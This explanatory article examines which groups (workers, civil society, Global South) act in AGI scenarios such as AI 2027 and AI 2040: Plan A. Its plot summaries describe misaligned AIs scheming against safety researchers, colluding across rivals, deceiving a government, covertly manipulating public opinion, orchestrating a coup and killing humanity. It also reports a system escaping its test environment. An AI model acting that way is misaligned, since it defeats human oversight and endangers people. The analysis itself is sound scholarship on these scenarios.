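# The absence of workers, civil society and the Global South from AGI scenarios

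## What is an AGI scenario, and when does a group count as an actor in it?

An AGI scenario is a dated, step-by-step story about how artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive and what would follow. In the best-known stories, a few US companies, the White House, China's leadership and the AI systems themselves make most of the choices, while workers, voters, campaigners and most of the world's countries either have things happen to them or are never mentioned. Critics object to this for several reasons. Scenario writers can reply that these groups may turn out to have little influence.

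### The technical terms

AGI means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US research organisation RAND, sets a slightly lower bar by requiring only most economically valuable work, at or above human level. Language models drafted most of the review, and the researchers checked and revised it. It cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. Their median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires somebody to put the machines to work, was 2116, 69 years later.

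The stage at which a scenario ends affects which groups appear in it. Sarma and colleagues separate the moment when a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from the later stages when firms deploy it and when it measurably changes the economy or world politics. They list labour opposition and public resistance among the factors that could hold back deployment. A scenario about hospitals adopting the system therefore has far more room for a nurses' union than one that stops once the system exists.

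Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Compute is the computing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that companies use to train and run AI.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tracks the speed of events with an "AI R&D progress multiplier", which is how many times faster algorithms improve with AI help than with human researchers alone. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes a week and a half of algorithmic progress in one week, including the time spent on experiments. The multiplier covers only better algorithms, which Kokotajlo and colleagues put at about half of current AI progress. The other half comes from more compute, so a multiplier of 3 with unchanged growth in compute would roughly double the overall rate of progress (half of 3 plus half of 1). In their example of a multiplier of 100, the cost of training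 a given model halves every 3.65 days instead of every year, but perhaps only five to ten times before progress levels off.

A high multiplier shortens a scenario's timeline. A strike ballot or a court case takes months, and in a fast enough scenario everything important has happened by then. But the half of progress that comes from compute still needs chips, electricity and building land, and many people outside the AI companies are involved in supplying them.

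### Forecasts, recommendations and planning sets

worker-participation.eu, a European website, defines a scenario as a possible future in narrative form and distinguishes it from a prognosis. Futures researchers use the word more broadly. Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, sort scenarios by what the user needs to know: what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. AGI scenarios come in all of these kinds, and leaving a group out is a different sort of mistake in each.

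A forecast describes what will probably happen. *AI 2027* is one, since it states that it aims at predictive accuracy and does not recommend anything. A forecast is wrong if it omits a group that ends up changing events.

A recommendation describes what should happen. For example, *AI 2040*, a later scenario from AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, is a plan in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Such a plan can be unjust to people it ignores, or fail because they were able to block it, but it is not flawed merely because events take another course.

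A planning set describes several futures for testing policies, none of them presented as the most likely. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes five. A planning set is flawed if it omits a future worth preparing for.

The method notes from the Centre for Future Generations show how a group can drop out without anybody deciding that it is unimportant. The team listed 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI, then kept nine that were, as far as possible, causally independent of one another. Each of the nine is either on or off, which gives 512 combinations. The team discarded the implausible or irrelevant ones and grouped the rest. Public backlash, defined as more than 70 percent of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress completely, was left out of the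 nine. The team classed it as an upstream cause because it works by making a halt to scaling or an international agreement more likely. They left out job loss because it is a consequence of how autonomous the systems become. This is a reasonable way to avoid counting the same thing twice, but it leaves the international agreement as a variable without including the public that might have forced it. The agreement requires at least twenty countries or regions, of which the definition names three: the US, the EU and China.

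In practice, people can use one type of scenario as if it were another. Sarma and colleagues advise officials to treat AGI forecasts the way defence planners treat a crisis over Taiwan, as something to prepare for even if it is unlikely. Officials who follow this advice would use a story written as a prediction the way they would use a planning set.

### When is a forecast also a "sociotechnical imaginary"?

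Some critics read AGI stories as sociotechnical imaginaries, a term from science and technology studies, the academic field that examines how science and society shape each other. *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling's proposal for a research project that began in 2007, defined them as "imagined forms of social life and social order" built around carrying out new scientific or technological projects. The early work was about nations. According to *Shaping the future*, by Hendricks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, Sheila Jasanoff broadened the idea in 2015 to "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". An imaginary is thus a shared picture of a good future, backed by institutions, that people expect to reach through science and technology.

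*Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2009), the first worked example, compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. It found that the US government presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might get out of control, while South Korea's government treated nuclear power as a means of national development. The two countries then responded very differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

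A forecast of danger can count as an imaginary for two reasons, even though it hardly looks like a vision of a desirable future. First, Jasanoff and her co-authors held that imaginaries both describe and prescribe attainable futures, and forecasts easily do both. A story that takes a US–China race as given, and covers only who wins, also gives a government reasons to race. Second, Jasanoff's later wording, as quoted by the anthropology blog CASTAC (2024), includes shared visions of "resistance against the undesirable".

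A scenario by five authors is not a sociotechnical imaginary on the day they publish it. According to the Harvard STS Program's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries*, companies and campaign groups can have imaginaries as well as states, but one person's vision becomes an imaginary only when other people come to share it and start working to make it real. Anyone who calls a scenario an imaginary therefore needs some evidence that officials, companies or movements took it up. The concept is easier to apply to essays by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, as *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) does, because those essays had institutional backing from the start.

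### Who the missing groups are

"Workers" here means people who live by paid work, together with their unions. They include data workers, whom companies pay to label, rate, moderate or record the material used to train AI systems. They also include the AI companies' own engineers, who appear in AGI scenarios quite often, so it is useful to distinguish engineers' actions as workers from their actions for the company. Engineers act for the company when they run an experiment, but as workers when they organise colleagues to refuse to run it.

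Civil society means organised groups outside government and business, such as campaigns, churches, charities and community associations. Voters overlap with both workers and civil society, but they can act through elections without an organisation of their own.

The Global South is a loose term for the countries of Africa, Latin America and much of Asia and the Pacific. There is no agreed list of these countries, and China is especially hard to classify. At the United Nations, the main bloc of developing countries speaks as "the Group of 77 and China", which names China separately from the group.

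If China belongs to the Global South, the claim that AGI scenarios leave out the Global South is false, because China's leaders are among the main decision-makers in them. The defensible claim is then that the scenarios leave out nearly all of the Global South except China's leadership (China's workers and public are a separate matter). If China does not belong, the original claim could still be true. Under either definition, the actors are not all Western.

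### Four roles and a deletion test

Being mentioned in a scenario is a poor measure of a group's importance, since a scenario can include a whole paragraph about a crowd that has no effect on events. From here on, this reference uses its own scheme, which none of the works above uses, to assign each group one of four roles: decision-maker, source of pressure, affected population or absent.

The test for whether a group has agency is to delete its action from the text and ask whether the next event still follows. Take an invented story of two sentences:

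> In March, dockworkers refuse to unload a shipment of AI chips. In April, the leading company postpones its next training run because it is short of chips.

Without the first sentence, the company has its chips and no reason to postpone anything, so the dockworkers pass. Now suppose the second sentence instead reads "In April the leading company starts its next training run on schedule." The strike can then be removed without changing anything else, so the dockworkers fail, however vividly the author describes the picket line.

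A group that passes the test may be either a decision-maker or a source of pressure. A reader can tell which by looking at whose choice causes the next event.

| Role | What happens in the text | The dockworkers in that role |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | The group's own choice turns the plot | They refuse to unload the chips, and the company has to postpone |
| Source of pressure | The group influences somebody else, who then decides | They strike, and the president, worried about the ports, orders the company to postpone |
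| Affected population | Things happen to the group, and its response changes nothing | Automated cranes replace them, they protest, and the training run starts on time |
| Absent | The group does not appear | The chips arrive |

Some cases need more care. A story may give two sufficient causes for a postponement, say a strike and a power cut, so that it still happens if either one is deleted. The reader then has to delete both and restore them one at a time. Or a company may hold back a product because it fears protests that never take place. The reader then deletes the fear, and if the company would have gone ahead without it, the public counts as a source of pressure. In a planning set, a group's role can differ from one future to the next.

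The test also measures only what the author wrote, so a group can fail it in every scenario and still have real power that the authors overlooked. This is a real possibility in documents from governments and experts. In its guidance on research methods, the Harvard STS Program warns that official texts tend to favour the imaginations of elites.

### Three complaints that need different evidence

People who object to the missing groups tend to run three complaints together.

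One criticism of a scenario that omits a group is that the forecast is inaccurate. Every forecast leaves out almost everybody, so the omission alone doesn't prove this. The critic has to show that the group would probably have changed what happened, or when.

Another complaint is that the story is unfair to those left out. Barkett notes that people suffering from poverty and disease in the developing world feature prominently in the two company essays as beneficiaries of AGI, yet have no part in writing that future. Barkett sets aside whether the projections are accurate and asks what outsiders would need in order to contest them. This complaint could hold even if a forecast came true in every detail. A forecaster can answer that describing unequal power is not the same as approving of it, which seems right for a forecast but much weaker for a recommendation. There is also a dispute about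 whether to focus on the future at all. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) describes a school of critical AI scholarship that rejects grand stories about the future and concentrates on present harms, including labour exploitation, so adding more characters to the stories would not satisfy these scholars.

The last complaint is that the story helps bring about what it describes. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that AGI is a fiction that passes for factual knowledge and so helps create what does not yet exist. Sarma and colleagues make the milder claim that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent. Their example is Moore's law, the observation about steady progress in computer chips, which Gordon Moore himself came to call more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy.

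Moore's law shows that a forecast can help bring about what it predicts. But chip makers built it into shared technology roadmaps and controlled much of the investment needed to meet them. A frightening scenario may instead provoke the regulation that prevents it. Close reading cannot show which effect is larger because, as Barkett concedes, it cannot show whether readers are persuaded. Evidence would have to come from budgets, laws and the decisions of people who had read the scenarios.

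The first and last complaints also conflict, because a self-fulfilling forecast turns out to be accurate. A critic can consistently hold both by arguing that the missing groups could change the course of events, and that scenarios without them discourage them from trying. This argument depends on those groups having leverage, meaning the ability to withhold, delay or redirect something that AI developers need.

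## Who makes the decisions in AI 2027?

The April 2025 scenario *AI 2027* follows a fictional US company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain uses each of its AI systems to speed up research on the next. China steals one of them, Agent-2, in February 2027. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its makers tried to give it. Safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, and in October somebody leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using the system, and the story splits into two endings. In the race ending, the committee keeps Agent-4 running and Agent-4 builds a successor to serve its own interests. The American and Chinese AIs collude, and in 2030 their joint replacement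 wipes out humanity with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee restrains Agent-4 and OpenBrain later shuts it down. The company then builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee, and by about 2030 the United States dominates a world government.

### A circle of about 250 people

Secrecy keeps most groups out of the story. When OpenBrain decides in January 2027 not to release Agent-2, only about 250 people know what it can do, apart from Chinese spies. About 200 of those people are at OpenBrain, including 140 who work on making the systems more capable and 10 who work on alignment, the problem of giving an AI system the goals its makers intend. The other 50 are executive-branch officials in the White House, the defence and energy departments, and two agencies for AI safety and cybersecurity.

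OpenBrain keeps the executive branch informed because only that branch can stop the company. According to a footnote, Congress and the courts can't because they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed. Readers may dispute this explanation, but it also applies to voters, who act mainly through the people they elect.

AI 2027 does not recommend this arrangement. In its list of takeaways from the scenario, the AI Futures Project warns that the public will probably not know about the best AI systems, and that a small group of company leaders and officials will therefore make pivotal decisions with little oversight. So critics who object that a few executives hold all the power are partly repeating the project's warning. A more serious objection is that AI 2027 underrates what everybody else could do about it.

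The four roles apply to the main groups as follows, although several of the placements are close calls.

| Group | What it does in the story | Role |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's leaders and the Oversight Committee | Keep Agent-4 running, or restrain it | Decision-maker |
| The US president and his officials | Back OpenBrain, attack DeepCent's computers, merge the US projects (slowdown ending) | Decision-maker |
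| China's leaders | Centralise AI research, steal Agent-2, offer a pause | Decision-maker |
| The AI systems | Design their successors, negotiate the final treaty | Decision-maker |
| OpenBrain's staff | Leak the memo, save the CEO's job | Source of pressure |
| The American public | Protests, disapproves, wants a deal with China | Source of pressure at the slowdown vote, mostly affected in the race ending |
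| People paid to record tasks | Supply training data | Affected population |
| Factory workers | Build robots under AI instruction | Affected population |
| Displaced workers | Accept compensation | Affected population |
| European governments and India | Demand a pause | Affected population |
| The Middle East, Africa and South America | Watch | Affected population |
| China's public | Protests around 2030, as part of a plan by the AIs | Affected population |
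| Unions, and most individual governments of the Global South | Nothing | Absent |

### Workers outside the AI company

While it trains Agent-2, OpenBrain pays people to record themselves doing long tasks. AI 2027 estimates the equivalent of 20,000 full-time workers at $100 an hour for 2,000 hours a year, which comes to $4 billion. For comparison, it expects OpenBrain to spend $40 billion on compute in 2026. It doesn't specify where these workers live or who employs them, but at that rate of pay they are probably skilled professionals.

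The recorders are hard to classify under the deletion test. Agent-2 would presumably be weaker without their recordings, so their labour matters. But OpenBrain also trains Agent-2 on machine-generated data and a growing collection of practice tasks, and AI 2027 never suggests that the recordings are the scarce input. Nobody refuses to record, asks for more money or worries about training a replacement. The only choice in the passage is OpenBrain's decision to pay, so the recorders are an affected population, even though they sell the company something it wants.

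In both endings of AI 2027, AI directs the factory workers of 2028. By then it can design robots much faster than anyone can build them. In the race ending, very high salaries and company shares draw displaced workers to special economic zones, where the AI instructs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses in every detail of building the factories. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month. In the slowdown ending, AIs watch every factory worker through cameras and explain how to install each piece of equipment.

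If the factory workers stopped work, the robots would arrive late. That would matter a great deal in the race ending, because the AI releases its biological weapons only after it has enough robots. A strict reader could therefore say that the workers pass the test. But AI 2027 shows them making only one choice, to take a well-paid job, and never suggests that they might have chosen differently. Nobody objects to the hours or the cameras. High pay and ignorance of the AI's plans could reasonably explain this in the race ending, but the workers still have leverage that AI 2027 doesn't explore.

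Job losses begin slowly. By October 2027 AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, but it has also created new ones, and unemployment has risen by only 1 percent in a year. In 2028 the losses spread. AI advisers in government then manage the change so well that people are "happy to be replaced". The phrase appears in both endings, in nearly identical sentences. In the race ending the adviser is Agent-5, which is secretly preparing to take over, and in the slowdown ending it is Safer-4, which is obedient.

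AI 2027 attributes people's contentment to extremely fast growth in the economy and tax revenue, and to politicians who have become unusually generous on the AIs' advice. If revenue really grew like that, governments could afford to pay people well to stop working. But AI 2027 skips the bargaining needed to settle how much people get, for how long, and what happens to those who lose their jobs before the money arrives.

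AI 2027 describes what executives who could obstruct a plan receive for cooperating, but covers displaced workers' consent in half a sentence. In the slowdown ending, the president wants to close the AGI projects of OpenBrain's five main US rivals and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. The rivals' leaders could sue or hold out for enormous payments, but they agree to cooperate in return for concessions, including places in the merged project.

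### OpenBrain's own staff

OpenBrain's employees have more influence than any other workers in the story. AI 2027 doesn't identify the whistleblower, but the leaked memo was internal and the newspaper's headline mentions an insider, so the whistleblower is presumably an employee. Without the leak, the public would not have heard about Agent-4 in October, and there would have been no outcry. The White House might still have created the Oversight Committee, since its officials were already nervous about the speed of progress and OpenBrain's power, but the committee would have voted without a public scandal.

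The White House also considers replacing OpenBrain's CEO with someone it trusts, but gives up after intense employee protests. This is the only successful collective action by workers in the story. It may also affect the plot, since a CEO chosen by the White House might not have proposed the compromise that the current CEO later does. Under that compromise, Agent-4 receives more safety training and monitoring while OpenBrain continues at almost full speed, which is roughly what happens in the race ending.

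The staff still have a surprising amount of power in October. New security rules in May had pushed out some foreigners, people with suspect political views and AI safety sympathisers, with little harm to the company because AI was already doing so much of the work. According to a background note in *AI 2027*, removing every human researcher in June would still slow research by 50 percent, but by September the remaining humans can barely follow what the AIs are doing. *AI 2027* doesn't explain why officials give way to people whom the company hardly needs.

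One possible explanation is that the employees' power by then comes from what they know. This fits a passage from March 2028 in the slowdown ending, where the Oversight Committee has to decide which election candidates may use its most advanced AI and gives both major parties equal access. Its motives are partly idealistic, but it also knows that insiders might talk, and that Congress, the public and the courts would react badly if it picked the winner. Insiders, the public and the courts therefore put pressure on the committee even though nobody leaks anything or goes to court.

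### What public anger achieves before the vote

In late 2026, 10,000 people demonstrate against AI in Washington. The Department of Defense expands its work with OpenBrain anyway, and the protest has no effect on the rest of the scenario.

By July 2027 OpenBrain's net approval is -35 percent, with 25 percent of Americans approving, 60 percent disapproving and the rest unsure. In August it is falling towards -40 percent. In response, the White House offers job training and unemployment insurance to placate people, points to the booming stock market, and then turns its whole attention to the race with China. Public opinion changes social policy in this part of the story but does not affect AI development.

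The leak turns dislike into a massive backlash. One in five Americans now names AI as the country's most important problem, Congress issues subpoenas, and many legislators want above all to stop AI. AI 2027 adds that Chinese and Russian propaganda bots, which had been trying to influence American opinion for years, contributed to the backlash. It doesn't present the public as fooled, since it says people were already suspicious, and in the story their suspicions about Agent-4 are correct. The foreign involvement does give officials an easy excuse to dismiss the anger, although the scenario never shows anyone using it.

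### The 6–4 vote

Both endings start from the same leak, backlash and briefings to the Oversight Committee. The committee votes 6–4 to continue using Agent-4 in the race ending, and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending. AI 2027 attributes the vote to slow down to "immense public pressure" and the members' own fears of misalignment.

Public pressure is therefore not enough by itself to make the committee slow down, since the same outcry occurs in the race ending and the committee carries on. It is harder to tell whether public pressure is necessary. AI 2027 doesn't indicate whether the members would have slowed down from fear alone, and the race ending doesn't settle this, because researchers warn the committee there too. The public adds pressure in the slowdown ending, but AI 2027 doesn't establish how much this affected the result.

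Company leaders and government representatives vote on the committee. Nobody on it represents Congress, the workforce or the public. AI Futures Project says in its summary that the decision-makers stand to lose a lot of power if they slow down. Public pressure for a slowdown has to overcome that interest as well as the fear of China.

AI Futures Project explain beside the branch point that they wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible. For the slowdown ending, they looked for the most likely way humans could stay in control from the same starting point. So public pressure succeeds in the branch written to reach a better outcome. They may think such pressure usually fails, and also that it is one of the few things that could help. They call slowing down the better choice, but reject many of the other choices in both endings.

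In the race ending, the public has little influence once the committee has voted to continue. In November 2027 China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development, and most Americans support negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why he would stop while winning. He agrees with them, and the public's support for negotiating has no effect on any later event.

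Even in the slowdown ending, the vote gives the public little control over what comes next. People are still angry, but they want different things. Some want AI shut down, others want to race faster, and activists talk about a basic income and open-source AI. Congress passes a few payments for displaced workers. Politicians can plausibly ignore a crowd that has no common demand. But unions, parties and campaigns exist partly to turn scattered anger into a demand, and the story shows no organisation trying to do this.

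In AI 2027, the president consults his advisers and the committee, and in February 2028 he decides to race China after all. In March voters mostly want AI to stop, but every candidate instead promises some mixture of beating China and staying safe. In April OpenBrain has superintelligence.

### Governments outside Washington and Beijing

America's allies learn little about AI development and have even less influence over it. OpenBrain has agreed to show its models to Britain's AI safety institute before deploying them externally, but Britain hears nothing about the systems the company uses internally. In August 2027 the White House gives limited access to Agent-3 to its Five Eyes intelligence partners (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) because it wants their goodwill in case of a conflict.

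After the leak, European leaders accuse the United States of creating rogue AGI and hold summits to demand a pause, joined by India, Israel, Russia and China. India is the only clear member of the Global South that AI 2027 names as taking a political position. The summits could be removed without changing the plot. The White House tightens its control over OpenBrain because of misalignment, the company's power and job losses, and AI 2027 does not list foreign demands among its reasons.

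The best-known passage about poorer countries is in the February 2028 section of the slowdown ending, where governments in the Middle East, Africa and South America uneasily recognise "their growing irrelevance in global affairs". AI 2027 attributes the same conclusion to the governments of all three regions and gives none of them a chance to act on it. The passage also leaves out South and South-East Asia.

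AI 2027 also has poverty disappear "even in developing countries" in 2029 of the slowdown ending, thanks to a basic income and foreign aid. In the race ending, poverty ends worldwide shortly before everyone dies. Robot factories also spread to new zones around the world in that ending, which is easy to arrange because early investors have become fabulously rich, and no host government bargains over land, tax or pollution.

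The Oversight Committee notices that it is deciding for other people. In March 2028, its members discuss whether their AI's instructions should balance the interests of all humans or only those of Americans. They mostly avoid the question because they have more urgent things to do.

Taiwan's omission is different because Taiwan clearly has leverage. In August 2027 its chip maker TSMC still produces more than 80 percent of American AI chips. Chinese officials discuss blockading or invading the island, and both powers move forces around it, but Taiwan's government never makes a decision.

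### Does anyone else hold a fifth of the world's compute?

The scenario's compute figures seem to leave room for other countries to play a bigger role than they do in the plot. In August 2027, US companies have 70 percent of the world's AI compute, including OpenBrain's 20 percent, and China has 10 percent. AI 2027 does not identify who holds the remaining 20 percent. If countries outside the US and China controlled that much, they would have twice China's share, and the scenario would need to explain why they are irrelevant.

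The scenario's background research does not support this reading. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, projected that US owners would hold 87 percent of AI compute at the end of 2027, China's four biggest technology companies 8 percent, and the rest of the world 5 percent. Because many owners rent out their chips, Dean also estimated shares by use, which gave the rest of the world 11 percent and China about 13 percent. Both figures for the rest of the world are well below 20 percent, so the gap in the scenario more likely comes from rounding or loose counting than from a hidden group of powerful countries.

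A separate *Compute Forecast*, by a team interested in Europe's position, attributes to the AI Futures Project a 2026 estimate of 87 percent for the US, 11 percent for China and about 2 percent for everybody else, an even smaller remainder. China's share is uncertain. The scenario gives it about 12 percent in mid-2026, while Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates just over 5 percent for Chinese companies at the end of 2025. The two figures are not quite comparable, since Epoch AI counted ownership of the leading AI chips sold in recent years.

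Dean expected the rest of the world's share of compute use to fall from 18 percent at the end of 2024 to 11 percent three years later. But the world's total stock would grow over the same period from the equivalent of 8.5 million Nvidia H100 chips to 100 million, so the amount used by the rest of the world would rise roughly sevenfold, from about 1.5 million to about 11 million. That would not let a country compete with OpenBrain, because the race depends on relative size. The word "irrelevance" doesn't capture how much the added compute could still do for a country's hospitals, companies or armed forces.

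### Who brings about the slowdown ending?

The last part of the slowdown ending includes many public events, such as an American election, a popular treaty and mass protests in China. The AIs or the committee make the decisions in nearly all of them.

In May 2028 the government announces superhuman AI, and the public receives a smaller version of Safer-4 without being told that it has instructions to improve public feeling about AI. In July DeepCent-2, the Chinese system, secretly contacts Safer-4 and admits that it doesn't care about China. The two AIs divide the resources of space and write a decoy treaty for publication. Safer-4 reports all of this accurately to the White House, while DeepCent-2 deceives the Chinese government.

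Both governments then accept the treaty. AI 2027 gives three reasons: the AIs make a good case that each side can check the other's compliance, people are uneasy about the speed of progress, and public opinion favours a deal. This is the second time the scenario names the public as a cause. But the AIs have already written the terms. Americans don't know the treaty's real content, and they approve it after two months with an AI that has orders to make them feel better about AI.

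The treaty rescues the vice president's election campaign. When people at public meetings ask who controls the AIs, he answers vaguely that a committee of experts does. His opponent wants Congress to take over. The vice president replies that Congress would be too slow, and the public is mostly satisfied. He wins easily in November. The election could have changed who controls superintelligence, but in the scenario it confirms the existing arrangement.

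In AI 2027, unexpectedly large pro-democracy protests break out in China around 2030. The government tries to suppress them, but its own AI systems sabotage the effort, and drones help turn the protests into a bloodless coup, followed by elections. Without the AIs' intervention, the government would have had a working security apparatus, and nothing in the scenario suggests that the protesters could have beaten it. AI 2027 adds that the superintelligences on both sides had planned these events for years, so the protests are the occasion for a change of government that the AIs had already arranged. An appendix describes the coup as something the American AI could orchestrate. Similar events happen in other countries, which then join a world government that has United Nations branding but is obviously under US control.

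The superintelligences and the people they obey are responsible for the outcome. In the AI Futures Project's summary, the committee holds power over humanity's fate and "thankfully" uses it in a way that is largely good. The appendix on who rules afterwards describes how that power might return to the public. A committee member could alert the press or Congress, Congress could demand control, and later elections could spread power further. The AI Futures Project also finds it plausible that the committee keeps its power permanently, and expects that the struggle would be mostly over by the end of 2028.

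### What the authors left out

*AI 2027* includes workers, voters and other countries, and in one ending public pressure helps decide the central vote. When a group fails, the scenario usually gives a reason, such as secrecy, speed, division or generous compensation.

AI 2027 contains no unions or strikes. Activists and the "AI safety community" appear, but no named campaign wins or loses anything. The scenario mentions civil society by name only in its account of 2029, when it raises the question of whether civil society should debate alternatives to a life of AI-provided luxury. No town opposes a data centre, although AI uses 38 gigawatts of power worldwide by the end of 2026. The narrative names no African, Latin American or South-East Asian country.

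*AI 2027* aims for predictive accuracy, so leaving out unions is a mistake only if they would have affected the outcome. The forecast drew on tabletop exercises and comments from hundreds of people. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its readers include Vice President JD Vance, who holds one of the offices it portrays, but this is not evidence that it affected policy.

In July 2025 the authors made their median estimate for a superhuman coder, an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, a year and a half later, but still treated 2027 as a serious possibility. In November 2025 they clarified that they had considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI when they published AI 2027, though their medians were somewhat later. In December 2025 they corrected a graph of AI capabilities and repeated that one of them, Eli Lifland, had a median of 2030 for the superhuman coder when the scenario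 was published. All these notes predate the progress of 2026.

The speed of events matters more here than the starting date. If the same story began in 2029 and ran just as fast, Congress and the courts would be just as slow by comparison. In the scenario, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything within 2027, but AI 2027 also treats the speed as uncertain and considers it plausible that this could happen up to five times faster or slower. At the slow end it would take five years, which always includes at least one US presidential election and two congressional ones. The slowness of Congress and the courts would then be a much weaker reason for leaving them out of the story.

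## Does AI 2040: Plan A give more people a say?

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project followed its forecast, *AI 2027*, with a recommendation, *AI 2040: Plan A*. In the plan, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and check each other's compliance, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project calls it the least bad plan it knows of. Because the plan describes what should happen, it could have given voters, unions or poorer countries a much larger part than they had in *AI 2027*.

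Scott Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America makes only good choices in AI 2040: Plan A, while everyone else behaves as they realistically would. Alexander co-wrote AI 2027 and contributed some text to Plan A, but he is not one of its listed authors and presents the post as his own opinion.

Plan A's authors do not expect it to happen. They give it, or something like it, a 5–20 percent chance, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a legal publication, that he raised his own estimate from 15 to 18 percent after an OpenAI system escaped its test environment in July 2026 and hacked an outside company. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, cites the project's own estimate of a roughly 48 percent chance that the deal would collapse or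 be seriously impaired within ten years.

Kokotajlo gives four principles for the deal:

- Buy time. Companies don't let AIs automate AI research at full speed. The two governments raise a shared ceiling on capabilities step by step, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of top human experts.
- Make research transparent. Companies publish nearly everything about how they train their models, though customers' conversations are supposed to stay private.
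- Spread AI widely. Companies in several countries catch up with the leaders, which Kokotajlo expects to follow from slower and more open research.
- Keep progress reversible. Chip production continues during the deal, so if the deal broke down, the new race would be faster than the old one. Kokotajlo guesses that 100 times more compute would make research about ten times faster. The new data centres therefore have kill switches, which the rival government controls, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

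### Who chooses the deal?

In AI 2040: Plan A, AI dominates the 2028 American presidential election. Both candidates keep facing questions about AI and "try out increasingly dramatic ideas on the campaign trail", according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement. The options include racing at full speed, slowing down by a few months, slowing down while obstructing China, shutting down AI development, and Plan A. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario leaves the winner unspecified, and that whoever wins carries out the policy they argued for.

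The election in AI 2040: Plan A gives voters a better chance of deciding something than the one in AI 2027, where every candidate promised some mixture of beating China and staying safe. If the candidates disagree and the winner keeps the promise, the vote settles the policy. But the story reaches Plan A without naming a winner, so the deal doesn't depend on who wins. The questions put to the candidates probably matter more, because without them the candidates would have less reason to propose anything dramatic. Voters therefore put pressure on the candidates if they, and not only journalists, asked those questions.

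Alexander describes the same step without an election. In his version, a series of alarming events convinces the government that it has no control over AI, and a "hypothetical wise statesman president" proposes joint regulation to China.

In both versions the president decides, and the project assumes that the decision will be a good one, as Kokotajlo acknowledges. This is a reasonable way to test whether a policy would work once a government had adopted it, but it means that nobody in the story has to force the president to act. No union, strike or campaign causes any step towards the deal in either Kokotajlo's interviews or Alexander's account.

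In reality, by contrast, about 1,000 AI company employees signed a petition shortly after the project published Plan A, calling for the government to be able to slow AI development and to coordinate the slowdown with other countries. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he found this very encouraging, particularly because OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed the petition.

### The missing politics inside the United States

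Several critics think the plan neglects American politics. The reader who quoted the line about the candidates asks why a president who thought the AI companies too powerful would not take them over, since that might be easier to sell to voters than a treaty with China. Friedman writes that an election mandate does not give a president the administrative apparatus to carry out the plan. The president would also need to win over Congress, which controls legislation and spending; the courts, which hear claims about property and the constitution; the states, which influence energy and construction; and the Senate, which must consent to formal treaties.

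Friedman is concerned with whether the plan could work, but his list also shows where other people could get a say. Pressure from voters or campaigners might lead Congress to refuse the money or a state to refuse a power line.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who advised on the scenario, objects to treating US competition with China as the starting point. He expects AI to cause serious political conflict inside both countries well before superintelligence, which would make both governments more cautious. He thinks an international deal would be sturdier if it rested on existing domestic regulation, and that a deal imposed from the top could help leaders consolidate power at home.

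Kokotajlo accepts part of this criticism. He told Lawfare that nothing important happens in the scenario until the deal with China, apart from minor reforms such as an AI Transparency Act in 2027, and that he possibly regrets this. He now thinks domestic regulation might be easier to pass, partly because there is already a lot of demand for it, and would make a deal with China more likely. He defends the focus on the race because policymakers already think in those terms, but concedes that Ngo may be right that challenging the premise is better.

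Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo now wants the United States to regulate first and then invite China to match it. His reason is that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing the American companies would slow the Chinese ones too. Regulating first would also give more people a say, because a president can negotiate with Xi Jinping through a small staff, whereas a domestic law has to get through Congress, where voters, unions and campaigns can lobby for or against it. The near-term measures he favours include whistleblower protections and a rule that companies use perhaps 80 percent of their compute to serve customers, leaving 20 percent for research.

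### What other countries receive, and whether they can refuse

Alexander writes that the US and China will at some point bring in all other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". These countries follow the rules and in return get data centres on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the future wealth. He says including them "isn't strictly necessary", because no other country can do much with AI, but calls it a nice gesture for a utopian scenario.

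The scenario's own wording is a little more generous than Alexander's gloss. A critical blog post, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, quotes a passage in which a ban on a training practice applies everywhere once most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider the practice unsafe. Other countries therefore count towards the majority, but the passage doesn't explain how clout is measured.

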